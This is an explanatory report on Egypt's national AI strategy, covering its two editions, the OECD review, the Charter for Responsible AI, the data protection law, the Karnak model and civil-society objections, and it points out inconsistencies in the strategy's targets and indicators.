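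The United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) *Maximizing Egypt’s Resources and Capabilities through ICT Project (MERC-ICT)* describes its eight-year partnership with MCIT, which began in 2020. The partnership might count towards the target of one major donor deal to fund AI projects, although it covers information technology in general.

### The Charter and the data protection law

The NCAI launched the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI in April 2023, with 13 general principles and 16 guidelines for putting them into practice. Officials told the OECD that the charter was meant to teach Egyptians what responsible AI involves and to show investors that the country followed international practice.

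The Charter covers government bodies, developers and companies that use AI. Under it, government projects should be assessed for their likely effects, including those on the environment. Developers should build systems whose decisions people can interpret, and tell users when they are dealing with AI. A human should make the final decision, especially in "sensitive or mission-critical" uses, a term the Charter does not define. People harmed by a system should be able to challenge the result and get a plain explanation of the reasons for it. AI should support workers and not replace them unless the work is dangerous. Foreign systems should respect local customs.

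The Charter is not legally binding. The OECD classes it as soft law, and its policy database describes it as a "guide". A person who received no explanation from an AI system would have to rely on another law. The Charter refers to binding laws on consumer protection, cybercrime and personal data. The OECD recommended turning the Charter's principles into enforceable rules and giving each sector more detailed guidance.

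The most important of those laws for AI, the Personal Data Protection Law of 2020, was not yet working. It drew on the European Union's data protection rules and gave people the right to see, correct and delete data about themselves, and to object to its use. MCIT had six months to issue the detailed regulations the law needed, but the OECD found that it still had not done so when the OECD review was completed. The Data Protection Center, which was to issue licences, investigate complaints and impose penalties, was not operating either. According to *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research* (Farahat, 2026), the center was set up only in 2025.

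Throughout Phase 1, public bodies ran pilots on health and court records while the main data law remained unenforceable. Egyptians still had some protection from the constitution and from older criminal and cybercrime laws. The Charter required anyone using personal data to obtain written consent "according to applicable laws", but the law meant to govern that consent had no regulator. MCIT was responsible for the missing regulations and for most of the AI projects. Officials told the OECD they worried that too much protection would make it harder to train AI. That may help explain the delay, though the OECD does not make this connection.

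### What the OECD recommended

The OECD also found very little public money for AI research. The state's main science fund invited applications for AI projects in 2019 and 2020 but then stopped doing so. The grants were about $100,000 over up to three years. Start-ups had a 15% price advantage when they bid for public contracts, but interviewees said officials still considered them too risky.

The OECD's main recommendations were to:

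- create a national AI fund with public and private money, and open AI research centres;
- teach the basics of AI in every ministry;
- measure the country's computing capacity and plan how researchers and small companies could use it;
- put the data protection law into effect quickly;
- support language models for Egyptian Arabic;
- forecast regularly which AI skills employers will need.

Several of these repeat promises from the first edition, such as a research centre and training for officials. The review is useful mainly because it shows which of those promises had still not been kept.

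### Rankings and the missing evaluation

The government often cites Egypt's rank in the Government AI Readiness Index as a sign of success. In the strategy's second edition, the NCAI reports a rise of 49 places, from 111th in 2019 to 62nd in 2023. The figures are correct but misleading, because Egypt had already reached 56th in 2020, before the strategy's launch. It then slipped to 62nd in 2023 and 65th in 2024. The number of countries in the index also changed, so the decline was smaller than it looks, from the top 33% in 2020 to the top 35% in 2024.

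Farahat reports that Egypt jumped to 41st of 188 countries in 2025, the year the second edition came out. It ranked first in Africa and third in the Middle East and North Africa.

Even a large rise would not show that the strategy had worked. The index estimates how ready a government is to use AI, based on factors such as its policies, skills, infrastructure and data. Publishing a strategy can improve a country's score before any ministry has used AI. The OECD attributed Egypt's small gains in the 2023 AI rankings mainly to its score for government rather than to better services. A country's rank also depends on other countries' scores. To learn whether AI helped Egyptians, the council would have to measure results directly, such as how many patients kept their sight or how much water farmers saved.

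The council does not appear to have published an evaluation of this kind. UNDP evaluated its own programmes with MCIT, but those were not the same as the AI strategy. The OECD's request for a reporting timetable suggests that there were no regular reports either. The NCAI's summary in the second edition lists what the government did under each pillar, but leaves out the original numbers and mentions no failed or abandoned projects.

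The promised plan for Phase 2 does not seem to have appeared when Phase 1 ended. The second edition took its place in January 2025, and the NCAI described it as the start of "the second phase for AI adoption in Egypt".

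## The 2025–2030 edition and its first two years

By the end of 2023, both possible deadlines for Phase 1 had passed, and AI had changed. The NCAI wrote in the second edition that large models in late 2022 and generative ones in 2023 had "completely changed" the industry's path and pace. The 2021 strategy assumed that each AI system would do one job. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text, can translate a letter, summarise a court file and answer a farmer's question. A country with a good model and the computers to run it can therefore build many services on one system.

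Talaat announced the new edition on 9 December 2024 and the council issued it on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Council for Artificial Intelligence unveiled second edition of National AI Strategy*. President el-Sisi officially launched it. At the launch, Talaat mentioned Egypt's hopes of climbing the AI readiness rankings, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt launches second edition of AI strategy 2025–2030*.

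### From four pillars to six

The council divided the new edition into six pillars and 21 initiatives.

| Pillar | Place in the first edition | Initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | An enabler; international work had its own pillar | National regulatory system; global and regional AI dialogues |
| Technology | Government and development uses had a pillar each | National foundation models; research resources; AI patents |
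| Data | An enabler | Data governance; Arabic datasets for priority sectors; open data and data exchange; privacy and security |
| Infrastructure | An enabler | Domestic data centre; cloud and computing; 5G and fibre; data centre sustainability |
| Ecosystem | An enabler | Investment; links between industry and universities; start-up support; public awareness |
| Talent | The capacity-building pillar | Senior experts; academic alliances abroad; cross-discipline courses; professional certification |

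Data and infrastructure gained most in the 2025–2030 edition. They had no separate targets in the first edition's table of main initiatives, and now they account for eight of the 21 initiatives. The council plans to survey how much computing power each sector needs, which is close to what the OECD had recommended. It still wants to keep Egyptian data inside the country, so it hopes to persuade large cloud companies to build there.

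In the second edition, government services and the priority sectors no longer have their own pillars or targets for pilots. The strategy lists many possible uses, from recognising crop pests to predicting faults in power stations, but sets no target for how many the government should build or by when. This makes progress harder to check in the area where the first edition fell furthest short.

The planned actions vary a lot in detail. For links between industry and universities, the council wants agreements with at least ten companies, a legal framework within six months, at least three research laboratories, and technology transfer offices in at least five universities. For science education, the planned action is to "construct a comprehensive AI education system" and the deliverable is a "STEM program". The deliverable for the national data centre is an implementation plan, so the council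 could complete that action without building the centre.

### The national foundation model

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The council wanted a national one for Arabic, with specialised models built on it for farming, health, tourism and other industries. A government institute in Abu Dhabi had already built a foundation model, Falcon, with 40 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

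The second edition gives the work to the AIC, which was to open a department for large language models, write a roadmap, find money, recruit specialists and examine existing models in Egypt and abroad. The government would install computers and choose the first uses. Engineers would then collect Arabic data for those uses, fine-tune a model on it and build demonstrations.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular job. It costs far less than training a model from scratch. AFTE cites estimates of $41 million to $191 million for training widely used models from scratch, and about €1 billion for the largest. The council calls its project "development/tuning", and most of the steps it describes are tuning.

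This was a sensible choice for a country whose only publicly documented AI computer had 68 GPUs. But it fits poorly with the idea of a national model, because the original developer would have chosen most of the training data and Egypt might have to wait for that developer to produce a better version. The OECD's policy database describes the goal as "Sovereign AI", meaning tools that Egyptians build with local data. A tuned foreign model would be only partly sovereign, although Egypt could run it on its own machines if the licence allowed.

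By September 2026 the AIC had developed a large language model called Karnak, according to Al-Dostor's *مصر تعتمد تقرير إنجازات الذكاء الاصطناعي للنصف الأول من 2026* (2026). It had also built an application for learning English and Bel-Masry ("in Egyptian"), a platform for speech-to-text, text-to-speech and translation. So the government has delivered a model of the general kind it promised, less than two years after the launch. Users would need to compare Karnak's scores on Egyptian Arabic tests with those of foreign models to judge its quality, and know what the AIC built it from to judge how national it is.

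### The AI law and the rules on data

The council promised an AI law, detailed regulations under it and a regulatory body. The law was to maximise the economic benefits of AI while protecting citizens from "high-risk or prohibited AI". Those categories resemble the ones in the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses and sets strict requirements for others. A Center for Responsible AI would write guidelines for classifying risks and train officials and companies to follow them.

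In January 2025 the council said the law was in its "final development phase". Amira Saber, a member of parliament, had already proposed a 24-article bill in May 2024, and in August 2025 the head of the lower house's communications committee said the government had prepared a new draft. The government was still working on its bill when AFTE published its assessment in July 2026.

Softer rules have moved faster. Egypt issued national guidelines on generative AI in March 2026. In September the council discussed a guide for public bodies that buy AI systems, a policy on officials' use of generative AI, and a charter on AI and children that covers harmful content, exploitation, bias and privacy.

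The data protection law also became usable on 1 November 2025, when the communications ministry issued the overdue regulations. AFTE still objects to vague provisions and to the ministry's broad powers.

Egypt also adopted its first national open data policy, which covers non-sensitive records held by public bodies. *Egypt Adopts First National Open Data Policy to Drive Digital Transformation* (Onyeagoro, 2025) reported that the policy took effect in August 2025 as a stopgap until the country passes a data governance law. The International Science Council (2026) dates its publication to September. In March 2026 the council endorsed the policy's "activation" and set up a temporary committee to improve access to data.

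AFTE reads the government's open data plans to mean that ministries will release nothing until the data governance law and its regulations are in place. If that is right, the policy could go unimplemented for years, as the data protection law did. The council's decisions in March suggest that it wanted to start earlier. The policy's success depends on whether ministries publish datasets that companies or researchers can use, and AFTE found that most government data was not yet digital.

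### The headline targets

The council's best-known target is 7.7% of GDP by 2030, but the second edition is inconsistent about what should contribute that share. It is the whole information and communications technology (ICT) sector in the list of strategic goals, but only AI in the chart of indicators. The ICT wording is probably a mistake, because its footnote leads to PwC's forecast for AI, which the first edition also cited.

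Other accounts differ on whether the 2030 economic target refers to AI or to information and communications technology (ICT). Arab News' *Egypt unveils updated AI strategy to boost Middle East leadership by 2030* gave the goal as an AI contribution of more than $42.7 billion, or 7.7% of GDP. *Bolstering AI capacity* (Moneim, 2026) also referred to $42.7 billion in "AI-driven economic value". The OECD's database refers to ICT in its summary and to "artificial intelligence and digital services" a few lines later.

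Anyone checking the result in 2030 will need to know which version counts. Statisticians can measure the ICT sector's output every year, but the sector includes telephone companies and could grow because people buy more mobile data. AI's contribution would include gains in farming, banking and manufacturing. To estimate it, economists must compare the economy with an imaginary one without AI, and two competent teams could get very different answers.

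A more basic problem is that the council's goal of having AI add 7.7% to Egypt's economy began as a PwC forecast, made before either edition existed. Meeting the goal would not show how much of the gain the strategy caused.

The council's target for specialists doesn't match its own baseline. It expects the number of AI experts to "double to 30,000", which implies about 15,000 at the start, but its notes on the indicators give the current number as 1,401. Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15% a year, while going from 1,401 to 30,000, a 21-fold increase, requires about 85% a year. The council may have counted two different groups, such as everyone with some AI training and a narrower set of professionals, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

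The council explains the increase from 1,401 specialists by the industry's growth to more than 250 AI companies. 250 companies would each have to employ about 114 of the new specialists on average. The OECD had found only 21 active AI start-ups in 2021. The figure of 250 seems to come from a ranking of countries, since the council's note compares it with 195 AI companies in Austria and 221 in Ireland.

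The national AI fund was to be worth $430 million to $860 million. The council justified this by observing that countries trying to catch up in AI spend around 0.1% to 0.15% of GDP on it. The arithmetic does not work for a single year's GDP:

- If $430 million is 0.1% of GDP, then GDP is $430 billion.
- At that GDP, 0.15% is $645 million.
- The upper figure of $860 million is 0.2%.

Perhaps the drafters used a larger, future GDP for the upper figure. PwC's $42.7 billion would be 7.7% of an economy of about $555 billion, and 0.15% of that is $832 million, fairly close to the upper figure. Or they may have doubled the lower figure. They also don't specify whether the fund would receive this money once or every year, which is a bigger uncertainty than the choice of percentage.

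Al-Dostor's list of the council's main results for early 2026 does not include the fund. *World Bank Pledges Support for Egypt's Second National AI Strategy Rollout* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the World Bank Group pledged in July 2026 to support Egypt's digital economy and faster use of AI. That pledge may bring money or advice, but it is not the standing fund that the council described.

The target for the public is inconsistent. In one place, it is for 36% of people to have access to AI products in their daily lives within five years. In another, it is for over 36% to "acknowledge AI development", which people could do without using AI. Some smaller targets are much clearer, including $150 million in venture capital for AI, 6,000 AI publications a year, an average download speed of at least 60 megabits per second and the use of AI by more than 10% of businesses.

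### 89 indicators, then 56 more

To track progress, the council built a Capacity Assessment Framework. Its staff broke international rankings, including the Government AI Readiness Index and Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, into their individual measures, picked those they thought suited Egypt, and sorted 89 of them under the six pillars. The framework scores a country out of 100.

Egypt's starting score was 43.6, the lowest of the seven countries the council rated. Turkey scored 45.2, Brazil 47.2, the United Arab Emirates 56.9, Saudi Arabia 63.6, South Korea 86.1 and China 89.1. All of these scores were preliminary. The council wanted Egypt to reach 55.1 after one year, 68.4 after three and 81.7 after five. Meeting those targets would take Egypt past Saudi Arabia's starting score within three years and close to South Korea's by 2030. The second edition assigns four initiatives to the first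 stage, eight to the second and eight to the third, leaving one of the 21 unassigned.

The 89 indicators include network speed, patents, electricity coverage and the ease of getting a visa. Most measure a country's capacity to use AI rather than the results of using it, so they have the same weakness as the Readiness Index.

The council also wanted Egypt to rank 45th in an "AI index" after one year and 20th after five. It did not name the index beside those goals. If it meant the Government AI Readiness Index, Egypt beat the first goal by ranking 41st in 2025. But the council compared countries using the Global AI Index, where Egypt ranked 52nd, and a rise in one ranking does not prove a rise in the other.

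The 2025–2030 edition included a commitment to assess the strategy at least once a year. In February 2026, just after the edition's first anniversary, the OECD's policy database still listed it as unevaluated.

A month later, in March, the council, now under a new communications minister, Raafat Hindi, approved the executive plan with 56 "supporting sub-indicators", The Egyptian Gazette reported. The strategy was by then almost 14 months old, although MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Launches 2025–2030 AI Strategy and Open Data Policy* described the approval as its formal adoption. It is unclear how the 56 sub-indicators fit with the original 89. At the same meeting, the council also approved a governance work plan for 2026. Egypt also started a programme with UNESCO to train officials from Arab and African countries.

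In September 2026 the council adopted a report on the first half of the year. Al-Dostor lists the main results as an educational application called Sia, a "smart judicial assistant", more than 40 AI applications in government and banking, and wider training and awareness programmes. Hindi also spoke of efforts to attract data-centre investment and persuade global companies to run AI centres from Egypt.

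Forty applications in government and banking would be a large advance on Phase 1, which had about fifteen known AIC projects, including those still in negotiation. The comparison is rough because an "application" may be a finished service with thousands of users or a trial that one office has seen, and the banks may have built some of them for their own reasons. Reporting every six months is still an improvement on Phase 1. The council is assessing its own work, so the next improvement would be to publish scores against the 89 indicators and let others check them.

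### The objections of AFTE

AFTE mainly objects that the government is moving too fast. It contrasts the second edition with OECD advice to begin with low-risk uses, run them for a long time, and expand only after examining the results. Many governments' AI tools never get beyond trials, and some have been expensive failures. AFTE asks what evaluation of the first edition could justify spreading AI to so many new sectors.

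The first edition was broader than AFTE claims. Besides education, farming, health and water, it had targets for pilots in culture, manufacturing and economic planning, and the AIC's best-known early system worked in courts. The question about evaluation is still a good one, and the council has not published evidence that answers it.

AFTE worries most about the courts. The council's list of uses includes helping judges with drafting and assessing claims against the law and earlier rulings. AFTE considers these uses a threat to fair trials and notes that the European Union treats AI in the justice system as high-risk. The danger depends on the task. If a program that searches for relevant rulings misses one, a careful judge may notice, but a program that estimates which side should win can influence the judge before the argument begins. Now that the government has launched its judicial assistant,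 it should explain which of these tasks the assistant performs.

AFTE also objects that virtual tour guides and trip planners could take jobs in tourism, which conflicts with the policy's promise to put people first. The Charter for Responsible AI allows job losses if the gains are greater, but calls for those who deploy AI to offer other work to the people affected. AFTE questions who would pay if a harvest failed after farmers followed an AI adviser's advice on what to plant. It also points to slow internet connections and the electricity that large models consume.

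AFTE mistakenly treats generative AI and neural networks as separate technologies when it criticizes Egypt for having guidelines for the first but not the second. Generative models are neural networks. Egypt does lack guidelines for non-generative systems, such as those that score loan applicants or analyze eye scans, which can also do serious harm.

Egypt's contact point set out the government's position on consultation in an OECD database entry in February 2026, before AFTE's assessment. The entry lists consultations with experts, stakeholders and the public, but the groups it names are ministries, businesses, academics and technical specialists. It therefore does little to rebut AFTE's claim that civil society and parliament had no part. The rules on procurement, generative AI and children that the council discussed in September respond to some of the same concerns, but AFTE wants stronger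 protection through duties that a citizen could enforce.

### Another strategy with the OECD

In September 2026 the planning minister announced details of a national AI strategy in cooperation with the OECD, according to Al-Shorouk's *وزير التخطيط يعلن تفاصيل الاستراتيجية الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي بالتعاون مع OECD* (2026). *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) pointed out that Egypt already had one. Egypt had submitted the second edition to the International Telecommunication Union two weeks earlier, according to ITU's *Egypt National AI Strategy, 2nd Edition (2025-2030)* (2026). Later in September the council adopted its progress report on that edition.

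The planning ministry may be preparing a third edition, a plan for its own use of AI, or a follow-up to the OECD's 2024 review. A third edition would be reasonable because the technology is changing quickly. A separate national strategy would be harder to justify, because writing the national strategy is the NCAI's job and a separate one could leave the other ministries even less sure of their share of the work.
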